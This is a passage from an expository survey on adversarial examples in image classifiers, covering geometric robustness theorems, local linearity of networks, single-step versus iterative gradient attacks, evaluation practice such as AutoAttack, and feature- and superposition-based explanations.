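Ford, Gilmer and colleagues use a related theorem about normally distributed noise in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). By this theorem, of all error regions with a given probability, the one furthest from typical points is a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary. So if noise with standard deviation σ makes a model fail 1% of the time, at least half of the noisy images lie within 2.33σ of an error. This is a small distance compared with the roughly 55σ that the noise itself moves a CIFAR-10 image.

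Gilmer and colleagues prove a similar result in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) for their two nested spheres. For a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% implies that a random point is on average at most about 0.1 from the nearest error, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. The limit applies to every model that makes errors, but a model for this task need not make any. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) points out that the spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3, so a classifier can separate them perfectly by measuring a point's distance from the centre.

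*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that can also classify the spheres robustly, without being given this rule. It links every pair of points closer than a chosen distance. Points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart and form one large group, while points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart and remain isolated. Nearest-neighbour classification fails on the same data, because a typical outer point is closer to the inner points than to other outer ones.

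In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues removed the need for errors. Suppose that the images of a class are spread over the cube with a density of at most U, and that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to that class. A random image of the class is then either misclassified already or within a Euclidean distance ε of a different prediction, with a probability of at least

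1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

The strength of the result depends on U. If the images fill the cube evenly, U is 1 and the result is strong. If every pixel is confined to half its range, the images occupy only 1/2ⁿ of the cube and U is at least 2ⁿ. For large n, the formula then gives a useful guarantee only when the typical change per pixel exceeds 0.47, almost half the full range. Real images are far more restricted, since neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

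The theorem is also weak for the max norm, which FGSM uses. Shafahi and colleagues note that under this norm their guarantee on the cube becomes empty for large n. For example, a classifier might check only whether one particular pixel is above 0.5. Half of all points in the cube would then need a change of more than 0.25 in that pixel to get a different label. This change is tiny as a Euclidean distance compared with 23, but large in the max norm.

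In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023), Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as n grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had already argued that image data become more peaked at higher resolutions, and that higher resolution should make classification easier. A recent book on the theory of deep learning, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

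### The same pictures at four resolutions

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of dimension on a larger scale. They shrank high-resolution pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so the number of inputs ranged from 12,288 to 480,000 while the subject stayed the same. The pictures came from three datasets. One shows 15 kinds of vegetable seed and another shows 30 kinds of food. The third, ResynthDB, contains AI-generated pictures, and the task is to identify which of ten generators made each.

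The researchers combined four network designs with four kinds of preparation: ordinary training, adversarial training, and two defences that first process the picture, by JPEG compression or by removing noise. They used four resolutions and three datasets, for a total of 192 networks. They searched for the smallest successful change to each picture with a multi-step Euclidean attack. They then recorded the mean squared error (the average squared change per input value) needed for the attack to succeed on 90% of the pictures the network had classified correctly.

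The table shows the results for the most robust network at each resolution. Taking the square root of the mean squared error and multiplying by 255 converts it to a typical change in grey levels.

| Dataset | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Food | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| AI-generated pictures | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

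The required distortion, measured as mean squared error, fell from 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ for the seeds, a factor of 15. It fell by a factor of about 6 for the food and more than 20 for the AI-generated pictures. Adversarial training gave the most robust network in every case except one, but it didn't remove the trend.

These figures lie between two predictions. If the margin grew in proportion to the sum of the absolute weights, the change per pixel would be the same at every resolution. If the margin stayed fixed while that sum grew like √n, the change per pixel would fall by a factor of 6.25 between the smallest and largest pictures. It actually fell by factors of 3.9, 2.4 and 4.7. The Euclidean norm of the whole perturbation rose, for instance from about 2.0 to 5.2 for the food pictures. The larger pictures are therefore easier to attack if we measure the change per pixel, which is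 closer to what a viewer notices, but not if we measure the Euclidean norm.

One of the four designs uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions. It resizes every picture to 224 × 224 before processing it, so the network always has the same number of inputs. The required distortion still fell as the resolution of the dataset rose. For the ordinary CLIP network on food, it fell from 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 6.1 × 10⁻⁷. Something other than the number of inputs must contribute, such as the fine detail that shrinking removes.

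Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also checked whether the geometric theorems apply to these pictures. For each class, they fitted a box around the images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and computed its volume. For the vegetable seeds, the geometric mean of the box's sides was about 0.45 at 32 × 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96 × 96. The share of the cube that each class occupies therefore shrinks at least exponentially with n, and U in the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues grows just as fast.

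With boxes this small, the theorem is informative only at a mean squared error of about 0.25 or more. Most of the successful attacks needed 10⁻⁴ or less. At such distortions, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is negative, so any probability satisfies it.

The volumes are rough estimates. Computing them requires more images than there are inputs, so the researchers generated at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and compressing a few hundred originals. Because so many of the images are near-copies, the estimates may understate how widely each class varies. But they would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for the theorem to be useful here.

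Small volumes don't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because the classes must also be far enough apart, and nobody can check that reliably for real images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore leave open whether the cause is the geometry, the structure of real images, the design of neural networks, or some combination. They measured only Euclidean attacks, so the size of the effect under FGSM's max norm remains to be tested on these datasets.

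As image size increases, forcing a particular wrong label generally becomes easier relative to causing any misclassification. For the vegetable seeds, a targeted attack needed on average 3.8 times the mean squared error of an untargeted one at 64 × 64 and 2.3 times at 400 × 400. The ratio also fell for the food pictures, but for the AI-generated ones it fell and then rose.

### The dimension of a class region

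Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that the important dimension is that of the region of inputs a network assigns to a class with a probability above 90%, rather than that of the input or the data. They sampled this region by starting from random noise and repeatedly moving the input along the gradient that raises the probability of the class until it passed 90%.

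They then measured in how many directions the samples vary. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the variances along the samples' main directions, the effective dimension is

(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

The effective dimension equals n if the samples vary equally in every direction and 1 if they vary in only one. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a class region had an effective dimension of about 3,060 out of 3,072, while real pictures of one class had about 10. On ImageNet, the figures were more than 130,000 out of 150,528 for the network and about 20 for the pictures. CLIP's regions were just as large, and the region for a caption of random letters was as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

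If a region extends in nearly every direction, an arbitrary input should be close to it. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a randomly placed ellipsoid in a space of 3,072 dimensions. As the ellipsoid's own dimension rises from very low to the full 3,072, its expected squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7, while a perturbation of at most 8 grey levels per pixel has a Euclidean norm of at most about 1.7. The example therefore shows that the distance shrinks as the dimension rises, but not enough to produce adversarial examples of a realistic size.

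Robust accuracy ranged from 0% to more than 70% across 18 CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation budget of 8 grey levels. All of the networks had 3,072 inputs, so the number of inputs alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a network is. Networks with higher robust accuracy had class regions of lower dimension, down to about 250 for the most robust.

It is less clear that the dimension of the region causes the vulnerability. The samples start as noise, which varies in every direction and has an effective dimension close to 3,072. If a network is fragile, a tiny change to the noise is enough to pass 90%, and the finished samples are still almost pure noise. The fragility would then cause the high measured dimension. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from real pictures and found that the distances to the region closely followed those from noise. That supports their use of noise to measure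 distance, but it doesn't show which property causes the other. None of the 18 networks had been trained to have lower-dimensional class regions. Training networks that way and checking whether they become more robust would be a direct test.

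## How straight the loss is along the signed step

FGSM uses the gradient at the original input for the whole step, so it depends on the other premise of the linear explanation, that a network responds almost linearly to its input over this distance.

### Measuring the gap

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, turn this premise into a number. For a perturbation δ, they take the difference between the true loss and its first-order estimate:

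gap(δ) = |J(x + δ) − J(x) − δ·∇ₓJ(x)|

Qin and colleagues measure local linearity with γ, the largest gap for any perturbation within the budget. It is zero if the loss is exactly straight throughout the box. They search for the largest gap with 50 gradient steps, so the true γ may be higher than the value they find.

A made-up loss with two inputs shows what curvature can do to a signed step. Let u and v be the changes to the two inputs, in units of the budget, so that each lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the loss changes by

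u + 0.2v − 2uv

At the original input the rates are 1 and 0.2. Both are positive, so the signed step sets u = v = 1. The first-order estimate predicts a rise of 1.2, but the loss falls by 0.8. One reason is that the step is too long. Along the diagonal, the loss rises by 0.18 over the first 30% of the step, then declines, dropping below its starting value after 60%. The step also moves v in the wrong direction. Once u passes 0.1, increasing v lowers the loss, and the largest rise in the box, 2.8, is at u = 1 and v = −1.

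The loss can curve even when the model is linear. In the linear model with 100 inputs, the signed step had a gap of 0.55, which came entirely from converting the score to a loss. A random change of the same size typically leaves a gap of about 0.003.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports a similar contrast for a ResNet-18, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 8 grey levels, averaged over 512 test images, the gap was much larger for signed steps than for random perturbations with the same max norm. Qin and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that the loss curves most along its own gradient. Both results would occur even if the scores were exactly linear, because the loss of a linear model can only curve in the direction of its weights. They are therefore weak evidence against the linear explanation, which concerns the scores. *Measuring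 the False Sense of Security* (2022) avoids this problem by measuring the gap on the scores.

### Networks with random weights

It is easiest to prove that a network is nearly straight before training, when its weights are still random. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study a network with n inputs, k neurons and one output:

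f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x)) / √k

Each a is +1 or −1 at random, each w is a list of n normally distributed weights, each with variance 1/n, and ψ is either ReLU or a smooth function. The sign of f is the predicted class. The input has a Euclidean norm of √n, so its entries have a typical size of 1.

With high probability, the output's magnitude and the Euclidean norm of its gradient are both about 1, whatever n and k are. If the gradient stayed constant, a step of length about 1 would be enough to change the output's sign. That is about 1/28 of the input's length for an MNIST digit and 1/55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

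Most of the proof is devoted to showing that the gradient stays nearly the same. In a ReLU network, the gradient changes only when the step switches a neuron on or off. For a fixed step of length 1 and 3,072 inputs, the chance of this is at most about 7% per neuron, according to the bound in the proof. The switched neurons have random signs, so their effects mostly cancel. But an attacker chooses the step after seeing the weights, so a bound for one fixed step isn't enough. Bubeck and colleagues therefore cover the neighbourhood of the input with a fine grid, bound the change in the gradient at every grid point, and show that the gradient can't change much between points. For ReLU, this argument requires rather more neurons than inputs, but fewer than an exponential function of a small power of n.

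They also tested random networks. With one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and neurons, a step along the gradient changed the sign of the output in all of 10,000 trials. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way once they were large enough. Bubeck and colleagues regard their theorems as confirming the linear explanation. They add that for ReLU networks a single direction, a₁w₁ + … + aₖwₖ, would work for every input, which fits the 2014 claim that direction matters more than the starting point.

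The upper limit on the number of neurons left open whether extremely wide networks might be safer. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes that limit and allows almost any continuous activation function whose slope grows no faster than a polynomial. This is possible because the paper shows that the network is nearly straight only along the gradient, rather than in every direction.

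The gradient is hard to analyze because it depends on the same random weights as the network's output. Montanari and Wu split each neuron's weights into a part along x and a part perpendicular to it. The part along x alone determines the neuron's input, and hence the slope of its activation. The perpendicular part is independent of the part along x, so it is still random after we fix all the neurons' inputs. The gradient is then a small multiple of x plus a vector of normally distributed numbers. The same split gives the distribution of the output after the step.

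In their most general theorem, the step only has to grow with n, however slowly, so it can be negligible compared with √n. The chance of success approaches 1, but the theorem doesn't give a rate. A second theorem gives explicit probabilities for activations with a bounded slope. The scale of the input still matters. If each neuron outputs zero until its input exceeds 1, and the network's inputs are so small that no neuron gets close to that threshold, a small perturbation doesn't change the output.

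These theorems use steps proportional to the gradient, not to its signs. For a gradient with normally distributed entries, the density defined earlier is 2/π, or about 0.64, and its square root is about 0.80. A signed step of the same Euclidean length should therefore be about 80% as effective, which makes little difference to the argument.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to deeper networks with a fixed number of layers. Layer widths can differ greatly, as long as each is at most polynomial in any other. A step along the gradient again succeeds when its length relative to the input is about 1/√n times a constant that grows exponentially with the number of layers.

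Their proof writes the change in the gradient as a sum with one term per layer and bounds each term. A narrow layer helps because all later layers depend only on its few outputs, so a much smaller grid can cover the possible changes. The proof also requires the narrowest layer's width to exceed a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, where the exponent is 240 times the number of hidden layers. The result therefore describes networks as they grow without limit and gives no guarantee at realistic sizes. The experiments of Bubeck and colleagues are more informative at those sizes. Depth can also remove the effect. If the number of layers grows like a polynomial in n, a random network computes an almost constant function, and no small step changes its output.

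### What training changes

Changing the sign of a random network's output shows that the network is sensitive to its input, not that it makes a new kind of mistake, because it makes no correct predictions to begin with. Its output is also small because the random contributions of its neurons largely cancel. Training can increase the margin, so the same step may no longer be enough to change the sign. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay close enough to linear for the same argument to apply.

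Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, answer this for networks whose weights hardly move during training. In this "lazy" training, a very wide network fits its data while each neuron's weights stay within C/√m of their starting values, where m is the number of neurons and C is a constant. They prove that every two-layer ReLU network in this region is vulnerable to a single gradient step of relative length about 1/√n. For any distribution of inputs of fixed length, an attack of about this size causes errors on at least 90% of them. The result doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so it holds even for adversarial training that stays within the region.

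The theorem requires at least n^2.4 neurons and at most a constant times e^(n^0.24). For an MNIST digit, the minimum is about 9 million and the maximum is about 140 times the constant, so no network satisfies both conditions unless the constant is very large. In experiments on smaller networks, Wang and colleagues found that steps of the predicted size succeeded, but robust accuracy rose as they let the weights move further from their starting values. Networks whose weights change substantially in training may therefore lose some of the fragility that the theorems describe.

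### Counting the bends

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it is possible to count how many linear pieces a perturbation crosses. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm that does this exactly. It follows a straight line through the input space and finds each point where a neuron switches on or off. The network is linear along the line between each point and the next.

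Sotoudeh and Thakur applied the algorithm to lines from test images to their FGSM versions, and to random perturbations of the same size. They measured the density of pieces, meaning the number of pieces divided by the length of the line. For one image of a bird, they report a density of 213 in the FGSM direction, where the network's classification changed to "cat", and 129 in a random direction, where it stayed the same. The table gives the ratio of the two densities in one set of comparisons. DiffAI is a training method designed to make networks provably robust.

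| Training | Median ratio, FGSM to random | Middle half of the ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 | 0.99 to 1.76 |
| DiffAI | 0.98 | 0.92 to 1.38 |
| Multi-step adversarial training | 1.22 | 0.97 to 1.51 |

Sotoudeh and Thakur found many linear pieces between an image and its adversarial version. They conclude that the results falsify the linear explanation, which they take to assume that both images lie on the same piece. But Goodfellow and colleagues only needed the network to be nearly linear. The number of pieces is a poor measure of that, since a line can stay close to straight through a thousand slight bends but change from rising to falling at a single sharp one.

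In a random network with 3,072 inputs and 100,000 neurons, a step of length 1 in a fixed direction crosses about 570 bends, but the gradient changes by only about 11%. With ten times as many neurons, the step would cross ten times as many bends, but the gradient would change by about the same amount because each neuron would contribute less.

Sotoudeh and Thakur recognise that same-piece linearity is a stronger condition than the explanation needs, and they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients on the pieces along the way. On average these differed by more than 250%. This is a more serious objection because it concerns the size of the bends, but it doesn't establish how far the score departs from the first-order estimate, since only the part of a gradient that lies along the step affects the score there. With 3,072 inputs and normally distributed gradient entries,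 adding a vector 2.5 times as long as the gradient, in a random direction, would typically change the slope along a signed step by only about 6%. In a real network the change is unlikely to be random, so it may affect the slope much more.

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* directly compares a linear estimate of a model's output with the actual output and reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports that the estimate successfully predicts the output after random or adversarial steps away from a data point. It also proves near-linearity around data points when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface. The two sets of results can both be right if gradients change a lot in directions that an attack doesn't use.

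### Taking many small steps

A direct test of whether one step is enough is to see how much better an attacker does with several. The basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues works as follows:

1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of its sign.
4. Return any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit, and keep all pixels in the valid range.
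5. Repeat from step 2.

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" uses a step size α of one grey level and sets the number of repetitions by a rule of thumb, which gives 10 for a budget of 8 grey levels and 20 for a budget of 16.

On the two-input loss above, the first step of a quarter of the budget moves (u, v) to (0.25, 0.25), where the rate for v is already negative. The next three steps reach (0.5, 0), (0.75, −0.25) and (1, −0.5). u is then at its limit, and two more steps bring v to −1. This is the corner with the highest loss, 2.8 above the original. The single step started from the same gradient but ended at a loss below the original.

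Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start it from a random point in the box, so an attacker can run it several times and keep the best result. Under the max norm, projecting means returning any pixel that has passed its limit to that limit, as in step 4.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were all similar, with no extreme outliers, which suggests that more restarts would rarely find a much higher loss. But the perturbations the runs found were nearly at right angles to one another and about as far apart as random points in the box, and the loss dipped between them. Some successful perturbations even had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so by the first-order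 estimate they should have lowered the loss.

This could not happen with two classes and a linear score, because every run would end at the corner FGSM picks. The networks are clearly not linear throughout the box at the budgets Mądry and colleagues used (0.3 for MNIST and 8 grey levels for CIFAR-10), and the signed step is one of many successful directions.

### One step against many

The table shows accuracy under both attacks at equal budgets in experiments by Mądry and colleagues. The wide CIFAR-10 network has layers ten times as wide as the narrow one. For MNIST, the PGD column shows accuracy under the strongest version of the attack, with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

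| Network | Budget | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, narrow, ordinary training | 8 levels | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, wide, ordinary training | 8 levels | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, narrow, trained on PGD examples | 8 levels | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10, wide, trained on PGD examples | 8 levels | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |
| MNIST, trained on PGD examples | 0.3 | 98.8% | 95.6% | 89.3% |

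For the wide network with ordinary training, one signed step reduces accuracy by about two-thirds as much as PGD does, so the initial gradient is a good guide for most images. For a further 29% of the test images, an adversarial example exists within the budget but the signed step misses it. For the wide PGD-trained network, the figure is 10%.

Not all of this difference comes from curved scores. With ten classes, the signed step doesn't aim at the closest wrong class, so it can miss even if all ten scores are linear. The choice of target also made a large difference on ImageNet. When Kurakin and colleagues aimed at the least likely class, the accuracy of an ordinary Inception v3 network was:

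| Budget in grey levels | One step | Many steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 27.2% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 29.5% | 0.7% |

The methods differ little at a budget of 2, partly because the iterative attack takes only two or three steps, but they differ greatly at 16. Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 made the one-step attack slightly less effective, which suggests overshooting, since a longer step never does worse against a linear score with two classes. But when the iterative attack only raised the loss of the correct label, accuracy stayed between 26% and 31%, not much below the 31% to 37% under FGSM. Repeating the step helped far more when the attack aimed for a fixed target label.

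Both the CIFAR-10 table and the piece counts suggest that robustly trained networks are straighter. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that these networks had up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in input. Qin and colleagues measured γ on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 grey levels. It was around 0.1 after training with four or more PGD steps but around 10 after one or two, because networks trained with so few steps can learn a loss that curves enough to defeat a short attack.

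It may seem odd that the more resistant networks are the more linear ones, given that the linear explanation blames linearity for the vulnerability. A bound proved by Qin and colleagues shows why there is no contradiction. For any perturbation δ within the budget,

|J(x + δ) − J(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ₓJ(x)| + γ

The first term is at most ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. A steep slope creates a vulnerability that an attacker can find in one step if the loss is straight. A straight loss that is nearly flat is not easy to attack.

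Qin and colleagues used this bound to train networks, penalizing both γ and the predicted change in the loss. On CIFAR-10, one such network had 54.2% accuracy under a weak attack and 51.1% under their strongest, while a comparable network with ordinary adversarial training had 56.8% and 48.8%. On ImageNet, their method trained a network five times as fast as adversarial training, and that network kept 47% accuracy under a strong attack at a budget of 4 grey levels. A more linear loss helped in these experiments, provided that it was also flat, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped that less linear models would resist attack.

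### What evaluations use now

A model that withstands FGSM may have no adversarial examples within the budget, or its loss may curve so that the single step misses them. Accuracy under FGSM can't distinguish the two cases. If the gap grows after a defence is added, *Measuring the False Sense of Security* treats this as a sign of gradient masking, in which gradients stop leading to adversarial examples that still exist. Masking may stop single-step attacks without making the model more robust.

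Mądry and colleagues describe a misleading FGSM test in an earlier paper, which reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 on pixels between 0 and 1. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can reach that accuracy. The single step had failed to find the grey image. Kurakin and colleagues had already advised against using FGSM with the true label to test robustness, because a network trained on signed steps can learn to recognise them.

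PGD can also miss adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues found that it rarely made their robust MNIST network misclassify images under a Euclidean limit of 4.5, even though changes of that size can alter the digit a person sees. The network had learned to convert pixels to nearly black or white, which flattened the gradient. An attack that used the network's predicted labels instead of gradients found many more errors.

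A stronger attack might succeed where others failed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. Researchers now usually report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients. An image counts as correct only if all four fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks this way. In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8 grey levels. One network with ordinary training classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and none under attack. Under FGSM, the comparable wide network of Mądry and colleagues classified 32.7% correctly.

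FGSM remains useful when speed matters more than finding the worst case, as in teaching and some kinds of training. It may also work better than multi-step attacks against models whose weights the attacker doesn't know. Kurakin and colleagues found that one-step examples transferred to other networks somewhat better than multi-step ones, perhaps because repeated steps fit the perturbation to details of a single network.

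Researchers in some fields still use FGSM alongside stronger attacks to test robustness. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of networks that detect intrusions in computer traffic, using FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD. The iterative attacks generally succeeded more often than FGSM, and all three succeeded more often against deeper networks. Networks with ReLU were much harder to attack than networks with either of two smoother activation functions. Since all three attacks rely on the gradient, some of the apparent robustness may come from gradients that are zero or misleading. Testing with an attack that doesn't use gradients would help to check this.

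## Explanations from features and from the training process

### Shared wrong answers

An adversarial example computed on one model often fools another, even if the two models have different designs or were trained on different data. Under the linear explanation, this transfer is expected, because if errors fill broad regions, a perturbation works on a second model whenever it points roughly along that model's gradient and is long enough. But two fooled models also tend to give the same wrong label, which broad regions alone don't explain.

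Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. A linear classifier learns roughly the same weights from different parts of a dataset, because learning algorithms generalise. Networks that resemble it should therefore share its errors.

To test this, they attacked a deep maxout network on MNIST and gave the altered digits to two shallow models, a linear softmax classifier and a nonlinear RBF network. The softmax classifier gave the same wrong label to 54.6% of the digits that the maxout network misclassified, and the RBF network did so for 16.0%. Much of this gap comes from the models' different error rates, since the figures imply that the softmax classifier misclassified about 65% of these digits and the RBF network about 29%. When only the digits that each shallow model also misclassified are counted, the softmax classifier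 chose the maxout network's label 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

If models chose wrong labels at random, they would agree on about 11% of their shared errors, since each digit has nine wrong labels. The 84.6% is good evidence that the deep network and the linear model have something in common. The RBF network's 54.3% agreement with the deep network is harder to interpret. The RBF network also matched the softmax classifier on 53.6% of their shared errors, and Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that it behaves partly like a linear model. But a damaged 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0, so any model that has learned the digits might mistake it for a 9. Mistakes like this would raise the agreement even if the RBF network did not behave linearly, and the test can't separate the two causes.

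The researchers conceded that their hypothesis doesn't explain all of the maxout network's mistakes or all of the mistakes that transfer. They claimed only that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer.

### Useful features that are easy to alter

If networks resemble the same linear classifier, we still need to explain why it has those weights. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people would notice it, and that an attacker can easily alter some of these patterns.

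Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021), in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, write the idea as an inequality. A feature f is a number computed from the input, and the label y is +1 or −1. The feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is also non-robust if an adversarial perturbation Δ makes it much less useful:

average of y·f(x) > average of y·f(x + Δ)

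The linear model with 100 inputs contains such features. Suppose each input has the sign that its weight associates with the correct label in 60% of a dataset's examples. Counting a match as +1 and a mismatch as −1, each input has a usefulness of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the inputs vary independently, the model classifies about 97% of examples correctly by combining these weakly useful inputs. A signed step with ε = 0.25 lowers the usefulness of every input to −0.05, so each is now weakly associated with the wrong label. An input that always matched the label would have a usefulness of 1, and the same step would only reduce it to 0.75.

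The best-known evidence for this account comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They perturbed pictures until a trained network misclassified them, then labelled each picture with the wrong class. For example, a picture of a dog that the network classified as a cat was labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures, whose labels look wrong to a person. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025), the new network behaved correctly on unaltered pictures. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the label in ordinary pictures.

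A linear model can produce the same effect. Suppose we reverse every label in the 100-input dataset and move each input by 0.25 towards its new label. The original content of each input has a usefulness of −0.2 for the new label, and the perturbation adds 0.25, for a total of 0.05. If a new model starts with all its weights at zero, its first step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average of the label times the input. The new weights are therefore all equal in size and have the same signs as the old ones, so the new model classifies unaltered inputs as the old one did. With a budget below 0.2, the total would be negative and the new model would learn the opposite rule.

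The outcome would be different if the perturbation used a direction that doesn't predict the label. In the earlier example of a tilted boundary, only x₁ predicts the label, but an attacker can fool the classifier with a tiny change to x₂. A model trained on these altered inputs with reversed labels would learn that x₁ indicates the opposite class, and it would misclassify every real input. Because the experiment succeeded on real pictures, it is evidence that many perturbations, though not necessarily all, contain useful features and aren't only the result of a badly tilted boundary.

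The linear explanation describes how small changes add up to a large one. Ilyas and colleagues mostly explain why the weights point where they do, which they attribute to useful features in the data. The two accounts differ more on why adversarial examples transfer between models. If several models learn the same non-robust features from the same kind of data, a perturbation of those features can fool all of them, whether or not they are close to linear.

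Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the model families for this vulnerability, while the newer explanation is that the model has correctly learned patterns that exist in the data. The newer explanation suggests changing the data. Barati and colleagues report that when Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features from the training pictures, the resulting models were less vulnerable but also less accurate.

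### More features than dimensions

Other researchers look for the cause in how a network stores information. They often assume that a layer represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations, the numbers that its units output. They call these directions features too, although a feature in this sense need not predict the label. A layer with 20 units has at most 20 directions at right angles to one another. It can store more features if their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. When one feature is active, the features that overlap with it then appear slightly active as well, an effect called interference.

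Suppose one feature overlaps with 100 others, with an inner product of 0.1 each. An ordinary picture might activate three of the others at a strength of 1. Together they add 0.3 to the first feature, which a bias of −0.3 followed by a ReLU removes. An attacker who activates all 100 at a strength of 0.05 adds 0.5, which is more than the bias can remove. This calculation has the same form as εmn in the linear explanation, with overlaps in place of weights.

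Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition causes vulnerability, extending a 2022 experiment by Elhage and colleagues. They trained 30 small networks to compress 100 numbers into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. When most of the numbers are usually zero, two features are rarely active together and seldom interfere, so the network stores more of them. They could therefore control superposition by changing how often the inputs were zero. They attacked each network by adding a little noise and taking one gradient step, limiting the perturbation's Euclidean norm to 10% of the average input norm.

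The attack increased the reconstruction error more in networks that stored more features per hidden unit, except for a dip in vulnerability where the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per hidden unit on data with the same share of zeros. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the adversarially trained one.

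The first result is harder to interpret than the second because changing how often inputs are zero also changes the test data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have hidden the effect rather than created it, since less of the gradient gets through when inputs have fewer active features. They also found that many robust networks resisted attack better than expected from their level of superposition, and they suspect that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

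Nobody can directly measure or control superposition in a full-size image classifier. For ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis instead measured the error of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of active features. This error should be higher when the layer has more features in superposition. At each sparsity level they tried, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately than those of ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than less superposition. But activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not their features overlap.

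They also counted how many autoencoder features were active on unaltered and attacked pictures, using 100,000 images for each condition.

| Part of ResNet18 | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

In the last stage, pictures attacked with PGD activated 2.8 times as many features as unaltered pictures, which fits the idea that an attack uses many interfering features at once. Pictures attacked with FGSM activated only 2% more there, although FGSM had a larger effect in the early layers. The difference may be partly because FGSM fools the model on fewer pictures. An autoencoder may also activate extra features simply because an attacked picture is unlike its training data.

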